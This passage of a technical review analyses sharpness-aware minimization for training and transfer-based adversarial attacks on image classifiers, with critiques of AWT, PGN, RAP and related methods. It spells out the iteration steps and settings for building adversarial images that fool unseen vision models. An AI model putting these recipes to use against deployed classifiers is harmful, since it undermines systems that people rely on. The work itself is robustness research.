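Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a bound on a network's expected loss on new data. With high probability, that loss is at most the worst training loss in the ball plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². A larger ball raises the first term and shrinks the second. They replaced the second term with weight decay (a penalty on the size of the parameters), so the bound is a reason to try SAM but doesn't guarantee that it works.

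In experiments by Foret and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with basic data augmentation, SAM lowered test error from 18.8% to 16.5% for a WideResNet-28-10 and from 19.7% to 14.6% for a PyramidNet, a larger residual network. Because a SAM step takes two gradient passes, they also trained the ordinary networks for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two results. The gain therefore isn't just due to more computation. A radius of 0.05 was a good default.

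### Separating the penalty's weight from the radius

SAM uses one number, ρ, as both the weight of the penalty and the distance to the second gradient. The weighted average of two gradients used by Zhao and colleagues separates them, because λ sets the weight and r the distance. With α = λ/r it is (1 − α)g₁ + αg₂, so α = 0 gives ordinary training and α = 1 gives SAM. With the perturbation held fixed, this mixture is also the gradient of (1 − α)L(θ) + αL(θ + η̂), a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the nearly worst-case loss. Their test error rates, in per cent, were:

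| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 5.74 | 5.24 | 4.88 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 25.22 | 24.23 | 24.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
| ViT-S16 (vision transformer), CIFAR-100 | 38.43 | 37.98 | 37.32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
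| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

The mixture had the lowest error in every row. For the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR, Zhao and colleagues first chose r for SAM and then tried nine values of α between 0.1 and 0.9, so the mixture had an extra setting to tune, which could account for some of the smaller margins. The results for WideResNet-28-10 are more convincing, because error fell and then rose as α went from 0 to 1, and was lowest when α was around 0.7 or 0.8.

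A smaller α also made training more stable. The original VGG16, which has no batch normalisation, often failed to train under SAM. SAM failed from the start at every radius tested when random patches of the CIFAR-10 images were masked out and the learning rate was the best one for ordinary training. At a lower learning rate, SAM's error was 6.17%, worse than the 5.31% of ordinary training. The mixture trained at the original rate and reached an error of 5.19%.

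Values of α outside 0 to 1 did badly. A negative α rewards a large gradient norm, and no such run converged. Above 1, the ordinary loss gets a negative weight, so the update partly increases that loss. The gradient norm then fell very fast, almost immediately to near zero at α = 2, and test error rose as it fell. A small gradient norm therefore doesn't guarantee a good network. The norm is zero at every stationary point of the loss, including bad ones.

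### When the radius is large

The first-order formula is a good approximation only while ρ‖g‖ is much larger than the curvature term. In the quadratic example, the curvature term is 4.6% of ρ‖g‖ at ρ = 0.1, and that share grows in proportion to ρ. But the two-gradient estimate of the product Hu is exact at any radius in this example, because H is constant.

That's no longer true when H varies. Take L = θ⁴/4 at θ = 1. The gradient is θ³ = 1, so the penalty is λ|θ³|, and its slope for λ = 1 is 3θ² = 3. The two-gradient estimate is

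((1 + ρ)³ − 1)/ρ = 3 + 3ρ + ρ²

which is 3.31 at ρ = 0.1 and 4.75 at ρ = 0.5. The second figure is 58% too high as an estimate of the penalty's slope.

For the min-max problem, though, the second gradient is exact. With one parameter, the worst change is a step of length ρ uphill, so the slope of the worst-case loss is also 1.5³ = 3.375. The penalised loss L + ρ|g| has a slope of only 2.5. At this radius the penalty and the min-max problem are different objectives, and SAM follows the min-max problem. If a method does better with a large radius, the reason may be curvature some distance from the current parameters, as Karakida and colleagues argued for the finite difference.

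With many parameters, SAM can also miss the worst point in the ball. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100. Starting from θ, the second gradient, g₂, pointed closer to the worst nearby point than g₁ did. But g₂'s direction was often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied a lot during training.

The quadratic example shows why g₂ does better. At an exact maximiser on the boundary, the gradient points along η. We can search for such a point by guessing η, computing the gradient there, turning η to match it, and repeating. SAM's first gradient gives the first guess, and its second gradient gives the direction of the next. In the example, g₁ points 14.04° from the θ₁ axis and g₂ points 13.14°, while the true worst change lies at 13.11°. This works well here because the gradient changes little across the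 ball. In a larger or more curved region, the second guess may still be far from the true worst change.

Chen and Zhou's method, XSAM, searches for the direction explicitly. It measures the loss at a set distance from θ in 20 to 40 directions within the plane that contains both gradients, then steps away from the direction with the highest loss. Each measurement requires a forward pass, but the best direction relative to the two gradients changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours, compared with 2.40 for SAM.

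The accuracy gains were small. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 rose from 80.9% with SAM to 81.2%, and on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 rose from 77.0% to 77.2%. The largest gain was on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 rose from 62.8% to 63.8%.

Chen and Zhou criticise Zhao and colleagues for keeping α fixed during training. In their own tests, a fixed weight chosen by grid search beat SAM but not XSAM. Their search also allows weights well above 1, where Zhao and colleagues' training deteriorated. One difference is that XSAM uses the weight only to choose a direction and takes the step length from g₂.

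Taking more uphill steps to find the worst point didn't improve SAM itself. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.9% with one or two steps and 80.7% with four, a small drop given the variation between runs. Chen and Zhou suggest that the path curves as the steps accumulate, so the final gradient may point in an unhelpful direction when applied at θ.

### Near flat points

At a minimum of the loss, the penalty is zero and the direction u is undefined, however sharp the minimum is. Near the minimum, u can be misleading. In the quadratic example, move θ to (0, 0.01). The gradient is (0, 0.01), so the one-step change with ρ = 0.1 goes entirely along θ₂ and reaches a loss of 0.006, but the worst point in the ball lies almost entirely along θ₁ and has a loss of 0.020. The second gradient is (0, 0.11), which contains no information about the sharp direction.

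Training on small batches adds noise, which Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, write as a random error added to the true gradient. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks and the error remains. SAM still scales the batch gradient to length ρ, so it moves the parameters the full distance in a nearly random direction.

Their remedy, CAP-SAM, shrinks the radius there. At each step it compares the loss increase caused by the perturbation with the increase one step earlier, which roughly compares the two gradient norms. The radius grows by a fixed factor if the loss increase is larger than before and shrinks by the same factor if it is smaller, within set limits. Applied to plain SAM, this improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the four networks they tested, and ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet-50 by 0.2 points.

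Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, do nearly the opposite. Their method, LE-SAM, chooses the radius so that the first-order rise in the loss always equals a set budget σ:

ρ = σ/‖g‖

The radius therefore grows as the gradient shrinks. They argue that this removes the gradient-norm penalty, because the linear term g · η now equals the constant σ, which has zero gradient. Only the curvature term ½ηᵀHη should then affect training.

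The argument doesn't match the algorithm. Like SAM, LE-SAM holds η fixed when it computes the second gradient. With η fixed, the gradient of g · η is Hη, which here equals σHg/‖g‖², the gradient of σ log‖g‖. To first order, LE-SAM therefore still penalises the gradient norm through its logarithm, and more strongly as the gradient gets smaller. The penalty would vanish only if the algorithm also differentiated η. Unlike in SAM, the length of η varies with θ, so the omitted term is as large as the one that remains.

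LE-SAM still beat SAM by 1.3 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 with three networks, and on ImageNet by 0.7 points with a ResNet-50 and 0.8 with a ResNet-101. Wang and colleagues also found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet-18, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction, was lower after training with LE-SAM than with SAM.

Two nearly opposite rules both beat a fixed radius, which is odd. This may be partly because LE-SAM caps the radius and reduces σ to zero over the final epochs, so it too ends training with very small perturbations. Each method also has more settings to tune than SAM. Comparing the two rules on the same networks, with the same amount of tuning, would show whether the direction of the rule matters.

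### Rescaled layers

A network with two layers, one weight in each, outputs θ₁θ₂ for an input of 1. The parameters (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. If the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to the output, the parameter gradient is (θ₂, θ₁), with length 1.41 in the first case and 10.0 in the second. So the penalty is about seven times as large for the second set of parameters, even though the network behaves identically.

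The ball has the same problem. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises the output by about 15% in the first case and doubles it in the second, mostly by doubling the tiny second weight. A first-order approximation may be good for one version of the network and poor for the other.

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) attributes this to SAM's use of the same radius for all parameters, and describes a remedy that allows larger changes to larger parameters. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) does this by dividing each change by the size of its parameter before measuring the length. The penalty then becomes ρ times the length of (θ₁g₁, θ₂g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are now the two entries of the gradient. In the example, that vector is (1, 1) for both versions, so both have a penalty of 1.41ρ.

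Removing the dependence on scale hasn't reliably improved accuracy. In Rossi and colleagues' fixed-radius runs on CIFAR-100, ASAM did worse than SAM on all four networks, with 78.9% against 80.5% on a ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues found ASAM slightly better than SAM on all three networks they tested, with 80.7% against 80.2% on a ResNet-18.

### Curvature that the explicit penalty misses

SAM and an explicit penalty agree mathematically when ρ is small, but their implementations can differ because the exact penalty misses the curvature at ReLU's kink. Dauphin and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet and found that they gave similar accuracy with GELU as ρ increased, but that with ReLU only the exact penalty lost accuracy at large ρ. These results average just two training runs per setting, but they are consistent with the other experiments on activation functions.

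A loss with a single kink shows how this can happen. Let L = 0.1θ + max(0, θ − 1.05), and start at θ = 1. The slope there is 0.1 and the second derivative is zero, so the gradient of the explicit penalty is also zero. A SAM step with ρ = 0.1 crosses the kink to θ = 1.1, where the slope is 1.1. SAM uses this slope to update θ, so the update is eleven times as large as one using the slope at θ = 1. Dauphin and colleagues describe SAM's effect as adding up the Hessian along the step, including the curvature concentrated at the kinks.

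They also tried replacing the worst parameter change with a random one. Averaging over random changes in all directions cancels the linear term g · η and leaves a penalty on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameter axes. Neither random noise in the weights nor a direct penalty on the trace improved accuracy much. Penalising only the trace of JᵀH_zJ, the part of the Hessian that treats the network as linear in its parameters, raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%.

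That more successful penalty is also a gradient-norm penalty, because the trace of JᵀH_zJ equals the average of ‖∇_θ L‖² when the labels are drawn from the network's predicted probabilities instead of the data. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that using the network's own curvature to help determine the direction of an update is useful, but that penalising it is harmful.

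## How is parameter sensitivity penalised while an adversarial example is being built?

Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), which Chen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, applies an update much like SAM's to a surrogate during an attack. At each iteration it retunes the surrogate using only the image under attack, then changes the image. It restores the surrogate's original parameters at the end.

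The method has three aims, one inside another:

max over x′ of L(θ*, x′, y), where θ* solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ρ of { L(θ + η, x′, y) + L(θ + η, x, y) } ]

AWT has three nested aims. The innermost is to find the parameter change η that raises the loss most, the next is to choose θ so that even this raised loss is low, and the outermost is to choose x′ so that the surrogate with those parameters misclassifies it. AWT takes one approximate step for each, in that order, and then repeats. The aims for θ and x′ conflict, because AWT updates θ so that the surrogate classifies x′ correctly and updates x′ to prevent that. The loss on the clean image x is included to keep the surrogate stable.

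### The argument for retuning the surrogate

Chen and colleagues treat the target as the surrogate with its parameters changed by some small η. They first argue that for any small η there is an input change δ such that the changed network's output at x is close to the original network's output at x + δ. An example that tolerates small input changes should then tolerate small parameter changes too, which would explain why PGN, an attack that penalises the input gradient norm, transfers well.

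The proof doesn't show that δ reproduces the effect of η. It assumes that a small η changes the output at x by at most e, and it picks a δ small enough to do the same. The two outputs therefore differ by at most 2e, but only because both are close to the original output. Setting δ = 0 also meets this condition, with a difference of at most e.

In the small classifier, an input shift δ can exactly reproduce the effect of a parameter change on the score. Changing the parameters from (2, −1) to (2.5, −1.5) lowers the score of x′ = (0.4, 1.1) from −0.3 to −0.65, and so does moving the input to (0.26, 1.17) with the original parameters. The required δ depends on the input, though, and at the clean input (1, 0.5) it points in the opposite direction. In a deep network, δ has to match many class scores at once, so it may need to be large.

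Across images, the norm of the input gradient and the norm of the parameter gradient rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect straight line). In the appendix, the correlation ranges from 0.82 to 0.98 on six networks, three convolutional and three transformers. The evidence for this link comes from these measurements rather than the accompanying proof, which replaces the product of each change and its gradient with the product of their lengths. That replacement is valid only if every change points along its gradient.

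However, they compare different images on a fixed network, whereas AWT changes the network. A strong correlation between the two gradient norms across images is to be expected. In the small classifier, both gradients contain the probability of the wrong label as a factor, so both are small for inputs it classifies confidently and correctly, and large for those it gets badly wrong. In a deep network, both gradients are computed from the same error at the output. Changing the parameters can affect one norm much more than the other. Halving θ in the small classifier cuts the input gradient norm at x′ from 1.284 to 0.601, but the parameter gradient norm falls only from 0.672 to 0.629.

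Chen and colleagues also have a more direct reason for lowering the loss at x′. To first order, the loss at the current example equals the loss at the previous one plus the input gradient times the step between them. For a plain sign step of size α, the second term is α times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Lowering the loss at the current example can therefore reduce this norm, but it can also reduce only the loss at the previous example and leave the norm unchanged.

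To avoid second derivatives, they then replace a direct penalty on the parameter gradient norm with the min-max problem.

### One iteration

Let x′ be the current example and θ the current surrogate parameters. One iteration of AWT goes as follows:

1. Compute the parameter gradient g of the combined loss on x′ and x, using the correct label for both.
2. Move the parameters uphill to θ + βg, with β = 0.005.
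3. Compute the parameter gradient again at that point. Return to θ and step against this second gradient, with a step size of 0.002. The result is the new θ.
4. Draw 20 random points around x′. At each one, compute the input gradient on the retuned surrogate, take a small step down the loss, compute the input gradient again, and average the two.
5. Average the results over the 20 points and add them to a running total of earlier directions, called momentum. Move each pixel value by 1.6/255 in the direction of the total's sign, and project back to within ε of x.

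The attack runs ten iterations and restores the original θ only at the end. The retuning therefore accumulates, and the tenth input step uses a surrogate that has taken ten training steps. In the first iteration x′ is still the clean image, so the first retuning uses that image twice.

Steps 1 to 3 resemble SAM, except that the algorithm doesn't use the radius ρ that limits η in the min-max problem. Step 2 moves the parameters uphill by β‖g‖, a distance that depends on the gradient, so the result isn't the worst case over a fixed ball. As with the unnormalised versions of SAM, the second gradient is approximately g + βHg, so AWT penalises the squared gradient norm. The uphill move is tiny while the surrogate classifies both images confidently and correctly, and it grows as x′ begins to fool the surrogate, which may be a sensible schedule.

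The penalty may also be weak. Along the gradient, the uphill move multiplies the training step by about 1 + βc, where c is the curvature in that direction. With β = 0.005, c would have to be 200 to double the step. If c were 20, about nine tenths of the step would come from ordinary training.

The small classifier shows how much the downhill step and the uphill move each contribute. The points are again x′ = (0.4, 1.1) and x = (1, 0.5), and the downhill step size is 0.5 so that the effect is visible. One step without an uphill move changes the score of x′ from −0.3 to +0.180, so the surrogate now classifies it correctly. The score becomes +0.287 with an uphill move of β = 0.5, and +0.181 with AWT's own β of 0.005. The uphill move should matter more in a deep network, which is more sharply curved than this classifier, but how much more is unknown.

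The algorithm sets no bound on how far θ can move from its starting point. If the search over θ ran to convergence, the surrogate could memorise the single image and drive its loss close to zero. The small step size and the limit of ten iterations prevent this.

### Adversarial training on a single image

The downhill step trains the surrogate to classify x′ correctly, and the input step then changes x′ to fool the updated surrogate. Adversarial training alternates in the same way, but here the dataset is one image, and the attacker keeps the example and discards the network.

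Retuning makes the attack harder. When the surrogate's parameters are fixed, the attack can exploit any of their quirks for all ten iterations. AWT corrects some of the surrogate's errors on x′ after each step, so a direction that relied on a quirk soon stops working. Perturbations that keep raising the loss as the parameters change are more likely to transfer.

The downhill step has another effect that Chen and colleagues don't discuss. Step 3 moves the surrogate roughly along −g, the most harmful direction for an attacker, and steps 4 and 5 raise the loss there. To first order, and leaving aside the clean image, the input gradient after a downhill step of size s is the gradient of

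L(θ, x′, y) − (s/2)‖∇_θ L(θ, x′, y)‖²

That is the attacker's penalty on parameter sensitivity, with the correct sign. So the downhill step penalises the example's sensitivity even without the uphill move. The uphill move instead flattens the surrogate's own loss.

### Results

Chen and colleagues compared AWT with eight other attacks on 1,000 images from a standard ImageNet-compatible set, using ε = 16/255 and ten iterations, and averaged the results over ten random runs. AWT examples built on a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, 59.0% of the time, against 49.2% for PGN and 11.7% for MI, which is I-FGSM with momentum. Between a ResNet-101 and Inception-v4, another convolutional network, the success rates were 82.4% for AWT and 82.1% for PGN.

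The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for AWT, 59.5% and 83.0%, but the same ones for PGN. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v4, AWT scores 77.0% in one table and 78.0% in the other, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two tables must come from different runs or settings. A 0.3-point lead over PGN means little when AWT's own score differs by a full point between tables.

The appendix covers three surrogates. Averaging its figures over all the targets, and leaving out the surrogate itself, gives these success rates in per cent:

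| Surrogate | Targets | AWT | Best other attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 transformers | 62.3 | 52.9 (PGN) | 9.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 9 transformers | 69.6 | 64.9 (PGN) | 4.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 9 transformers | 42.0 | 41.3 (NCS) | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 7 convolutional networks | 81.6 | 76.9 (PGN) | 4.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 7 convolutional networks | 84.1 | 82.4 (PGN) | 1.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 7 convolutional networks | 73.0 | 71.5 (NCS) | 1.6 |

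NCS is another attack that looks for flat regions of the input loss. The paper's abstract reports average gains of nearly 5 points on convolutional networks and 10 on transformers, but only the ResNet-50 rows match those figures. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NCS beat AWT on two of the sixteen targets. Chen and colleagues used the same two step sizes for every surrogate, which may happen to suit ResNet-50.

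AWT takes its input step in much the same way as PGN, with the same number of random points, neighbourhood size and weighting. The difference in performance between the two attacks is therefore a fair estimate of how much retuning adds overall.

A second experiment also isolates the retuning. Chen and colleagues added it, without the sampling in step 4, to four attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. DIM resizes and pads it, TIM shifts it, SIM rescales its pixel values, and Admix blends in a little of another image. Retuning raised the success rates of examples built on ResNet-50 in every case:

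| Attack | Inception-v4, alone | Inception-v4, with retuning | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 43.3 | 48.5 | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| TIM | 31.5 | 39.4 | 18.0 | 21.2 |
| Admix | 49.7 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 32.6 |
| SIM | 39.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 31.6 |

The paper reports these gains inconsistently. For Admix on Inception-v3, the text gives an increase from 62.3% to 66.2% and the table gives one from 52.1% to 61.6%, though both are sizeable.

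The main result has held up in tests by other researchers. In their 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues ran AWT from a ResNet-50 and fooled a vision transformer 60.0% of the time, compared with 50.1% for PGN. Over thirteen models, including five defences and the surrogate itself, AWT averaged 74.4% and PGN 70.6%. The gain was again larger on transformers than on convolutional networks, and on Inception-v3 it was only one percentage point (86.5% against 85.5%).

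AWT is no longer the strongest attack. In the same benchmark, MEF, which flattens the loss only in the input, averaged 77.5%. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack, averaged 86.4% and fooled the vision transformer 75.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike AWT, methods like DRA need extra data resembling the target's training data. An attacker who has such data seems to do better by using it. OPS, which combines many input transformations with random perturbations, reached 91.2%. The benchmark doesn't give every attack the same amount of computation, so these averages don't show which attack uses computation most efficiently.

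### A weak comparison attack

RAP, one of the eight comparison attacks, performed suspiciously badly. It searches for examples that still work after the worst small change to the input. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, it did slightly worse than MI on every target. On ViT-B/16, for instance, RAP reached 10.8% and MI 11.7%.

Others have found RAP much stronger than MI. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, RAP fooled the vision transformer 23.8% of the time and MI 14.5%. RAP's average was 53.6% and MI's was 38.3%. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, built examples on a ResNet-34 with a smaller ε of 8/255, and RAP fooled Inception-v3 50.3% of the time, compared with 36.8% for MI.

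A possible cause is RAP's late start. RAP runs as an ordinary attack for its first 100 steps and only then begins to add the worst-case input change. Chen and colleagues list 400 steps for RAP, which would leave 300 with the change, but their general settings give ten iterations. If RAP ran for only ten, it never added the worst-case change and would behave like a plain attack. Its results do resemble a plain attack's, but this explanation is a guess about the code.

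MI was weak too, fooling the ResNet-50 on which it built its examples only 79.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The two groups may have used ResNet-50s with different pretrained parameters. None of this casts doubt on AWT's lead over PGN, which both groups found, but the large gaps between AWT and the older attacks in Chen and colleagues' tables may be exaggerated.

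### A score for transferability

Chen and colleagues also propose a way to predict transfer without a target. They add random noise to the surrogate's parameters, measure how much its output on an adversarial example changes, and average over ten draws. A low score means the example is insensitive to the parameters, so it should transfer well.

They tested the sensitivity score on 100 examples that MI had built on a ResNet-50. For each example, they measured how much it changed VGG-16's raw score for the correct label. The correlation between the two was −0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation, so examples with low sensitivity tended to transfer better. The test covers one attack and one target, and it doesn't show that low sensitivity causes transfer. An image close to many networks' decision boundaries, for example, might have both properties.

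Across attacks, the score does much worse. These are the scores on ResNet-50 at three strengths of noise, beside the success rates on ViT-B/16 from the appendix:

| Attack | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 | Success on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.193 | 1.751 | 15.934 | 11.7% |
| PGN | 0.224 | 1.978 | 16.643 | 49.2% |
| NCS | 0.197 | 1.646 | 16.351 | 49.1% |
| AWT | 0.184 | 1.642 | 15.852 | 59.5% |

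Chen and colleagues emphasise that AWT has the lowest score in every column. But PGN scores higher than MI in every column, and its adversarial examples still transfer about four times as often. Chen and colleagues attribute such mismatches between score and transfer to drawing too few noise samples, and accept that the score may leave out much of what determines transfer between different architectures.

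The scores grow roughly tenfold when the noise does, as a first-order response would, so they measure almost directly how sensitive the output is to the parameters. The table contains evidence for and against the theory behind AWT. Adding retuning to PGN's input step lowers sensitivity by about 17% at the two smaller noise levels, and transfer improves. But AWT's examples are only 0.5% to 6% less sensitive than MI's, which can hardly explain a fivefold increase in success on ViT-B/16.

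### Retuning or flatness

AWT is a light form of adversarial training, so it may improve transfer for the same reason as ordinary adversarial training of a surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) shows that adversarial training implicitly penalises the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. A surrogate trained against weak attacks quickly becomes smoother, while its input gradients remain fairly similar to the target's, and transfer improves. Training against stronger attacks makes the surrogate little smoother and its gradients less similar to the target's, which may be why transfer then falls.

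AWT's ten small training steps could give a surrogate this kind of slight robustness on the image being attacked. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* trained whole networks, so applying its result to a single image is a conjecture. *Defense That Attacks* supports the broader point. In its test on 2,000 ImageNet images, examples built on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy more than examples built on ordinary ones, averaged over 32 pairs of surrogate and target.

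This explanation depends on smoothness in the input but not on the uphill move in the parameters. Chen and colleagues report no run with β = 0, so we can't tell from their experiments whether that move contributes anything. The comparison with PGN and the tests with input transformations both add the uphill and downhill moves at once.

The downhill step both trains the surrogate and penalises the example's sensitivity to the parameters, so a run with β = 0 would not separate the two effects. Restoring θ after every iteration would help, because it would keep the penalty from each downhill step but stop the training from accumulating. Retuning on the clean image alone would also be a useful comparison, since it changes the surrogate without training it to resist x′.

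Retuning one surrogate also has limits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different images need different surrogate parameters, so the attack has to repeat the retuning for each example, with two extra backward passes per iteration. They also acknowledge that targets differ from the surrogate in architecture and training data, which no small change to θ can represent. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) instead fine-tunes networks of five architectures for 40 epochs each and saves a copy after every epoch, giving 200 surrogates. The attack then looks for examples that are flat across this collection. This covers differences in architecture that AWT can't, but the attacker needs training data and has to train five networks before building the first example.

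## Would flattening the input loss, or averaging over random parameters, do as well?

AWT retunes the surrogate for every image. An attacker can instead keep the surrogate fixed and look for an example whose loss stays high when the input changes slightly, vary the surrogate's parameters at random, or prepare the surrogate once before any attack. All of these improve transfer. Surrogates fine-tuned in advance give the highest success rates, but fine-tuning requires training data, and few of the published comparisons are fair.

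### Penalising the input gradient

The simplest version penalises the input gradient norm at the current example. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, maximise

L(θ, x′, y) − λ‖∇_x L(θ, x′, y)‖

They consider the Hessian too large to compute and use a finite difference. If g₁ is the input gradient at x′ and g₂ is the gradient a distance r uphill, each step follows

(1 + β) · g₁ − β · g₂, with β = λ/r

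This is the formula that Zhao and colleagues used in training, with the sign of the penalty reversed. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 8/255, the penalty raised I-FGSM's average success rate on ten other convolutional networks from 27.5% to 54.0%.

Wu and colleagues set r to 0.01. Spread over an image's roughly 150,000 pixel values, this changes each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. The attack therefore measures the slope and curvature of the loss only very close to x′.

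PGN, whose input step AWT borrows, covers a much wider area. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, start from the objective

L(θ, x′, y) − λ · max over x″ within ζ of x′ of ‖∇_x L(θ, x″, y)‖

Finding the steepest point in the neighbourhood would require a separate search, so PGN draws 20 random points in each iteration instead. These points may differ from x′ by up to 3ε in each pixel value, three times the change the attacker may make to the image. At each point, PGN averages the gradient with the gradient a short step downhill, so ten iterations take 400 gradient passes per image.

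To compute its second gradient, PGN steps in the direction that lowers the loss, while the GNP attack steps in the direction that raises it. The two give the same penalty to first order, but PGN's lower-loss point is also the worst nearby input for an attacker. Using only the second gradient would amount to applying SAM to the input. Ge and colleagues found that weighting the two gradients equally gave the best transfer. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a mixture beat SAM in training.

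They also timed the penalty on I-FGSM, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The success rates here are averages over four other networks:

| Version | Success | Time for 1,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.1% | 52 s | 1,631 MiB |
| Finite difference | 39.2% | 96 s | 1,631 MiB |
| Exact penalty | 40.5% | 470 s | 7,887 MiB |

Ge and colleagues say the exact version computes the Hessian. For a 299-by-299 colour image, that matrix would fill about 288 GB, so their program must have computed Hessian-vector products by double backpropagation instead. This should take about as long as the finite difference. The surrogate's parameters are fixed, so neither method needs weight gradients, and each takes four matrix multiplications per layer. But the exact version took almost five times as long, probably for the same reasons as in training.

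The penalty alone added about nine percentage points, a small part of PGN's advantage. On Inception-v4, I-FGSM with the finite-difference penalty reached 37.9%, MI reached 51.0%, and the full PGN attack reached 90.6%. Most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over 20 points in a wide neighbourhood. The penalty still helps, because transfer rose as its weight increased from zero to the best setting.

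### The worst nearby input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that a slight change in the surrogate's parameters can ruin an example that sits on a sharp peak. But their method, RAP, changes the input instead of the parameters. In the notation used here, it seeks

max over x′ of [ min over n of L(θ, x′ + n, y) ], with every entry of n at most εₙ in size

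The inner step searches for the change n that weakens the attack most, using several small sign-gradient steps down the loss. The outer step then moves x′ along the gradient computed at x′ + n. For small εₙ, this penalises the L1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of its absolute entries), because the L1 norm is dual to the L∞ norm that limits n.

However, Qin and colleagues set εₙ to 16/255 in most experiments, the same as ε. The inner step can then undo the whole attack, since n = x − x′ restores the original image. The exact inner minimum therefore can't exceed the loss on the original, whatever x′ is. In the small classifier, the worst change to x′ = (0.4, 1.1) leads back to x = (1, 0.5), where the loss is 0.201. RAP can still work because it uses the inner result only to decide where to compute the next gradient. When the loss is curved, that gradient can point in a better direction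 than the one at x′.

Flatness can't be the only aim, because the original image may well lie in a flat region where the loss is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* argues more generally that an attack has to keep the loss maximum high while flattening it.

Ge and colleagues compared RAP with PGN and with VMI, which corrects each gradient using gradients at random nearby points. These are average success rates in per cent for examples built on Inception-v3:

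| Attack | 3 ordinary networks | 3 adversarially trained networks | Gradient passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 48.6 | 18.5 | 10 |
| VMI | 70.1 | 36.1 | 210 |
| RAP | 80.1 | 46.7 | about 3,400 |
| PGN | 87.1 | 58.5 | 400 |

With each of the four surrogates tested, PGN beat RAP on every unseen network and used about an eighth as many gradient passes. So a long search for the worst input did less well than a short step from each of many random points. RAP's large radius may partly explain the gap, and the two attacks also differ in other ways.

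New attacks often perform better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Wang and colleagues found in their benchmark that several gradient-based attacks published after VMI did no better than VMI. They treat this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the field.

In 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *STAR*, put RAP inside an attack that repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. STAR minimises

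artistic loss + λ · (attack loss at the worst nearby image)

where the attack loss is low when the surrogate is wrong. The artistic loss keeps the content and edges of the photograph, copies the artwork's style and discourages noise. The inner search takes 40 steps. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, STAR averaged 94% success on five other ImageNet networks, compared with 66% for AdvST, an earlier style-transfer attack.

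It's hard to tell how much of this comes from RAP. The comparison attacks all change an image's colours, style or content, and none is RAP or PGN on its own. STAR also randomly resizes and rescales images while computing gradients, which is known to improve transfer. To isolate RAP, Luo and colleagues removed the adversarial loss. Success fell from 99% to 71% according to the text, but the table lists 85%. Either way, removing that loss removes the attack objective along with RAP. A better test would keep the objective and set the inner change to zero.

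### Sampling the surrogate's parameters

*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the parameter change η between surrogate and target follows a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every parameter. At each step, the attack draws new values of η and follows the input gradient averaged over them. This needs no training.

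As in training, averaging the loss over small random parameter changes cancels the linear term and leaves a term that depends on the trace of the Hessian. An attacker who maximises the average loss therefore avoids narrow peaks, where the curvatures are negative, but is not penalised for a slope as in the worst-case problem.

Li and colleagues use the worst case in a separate stage, when they fine-tune the surrogate on training data before the attack. They begin with

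min over θ of the average over random η of L(θ + η)

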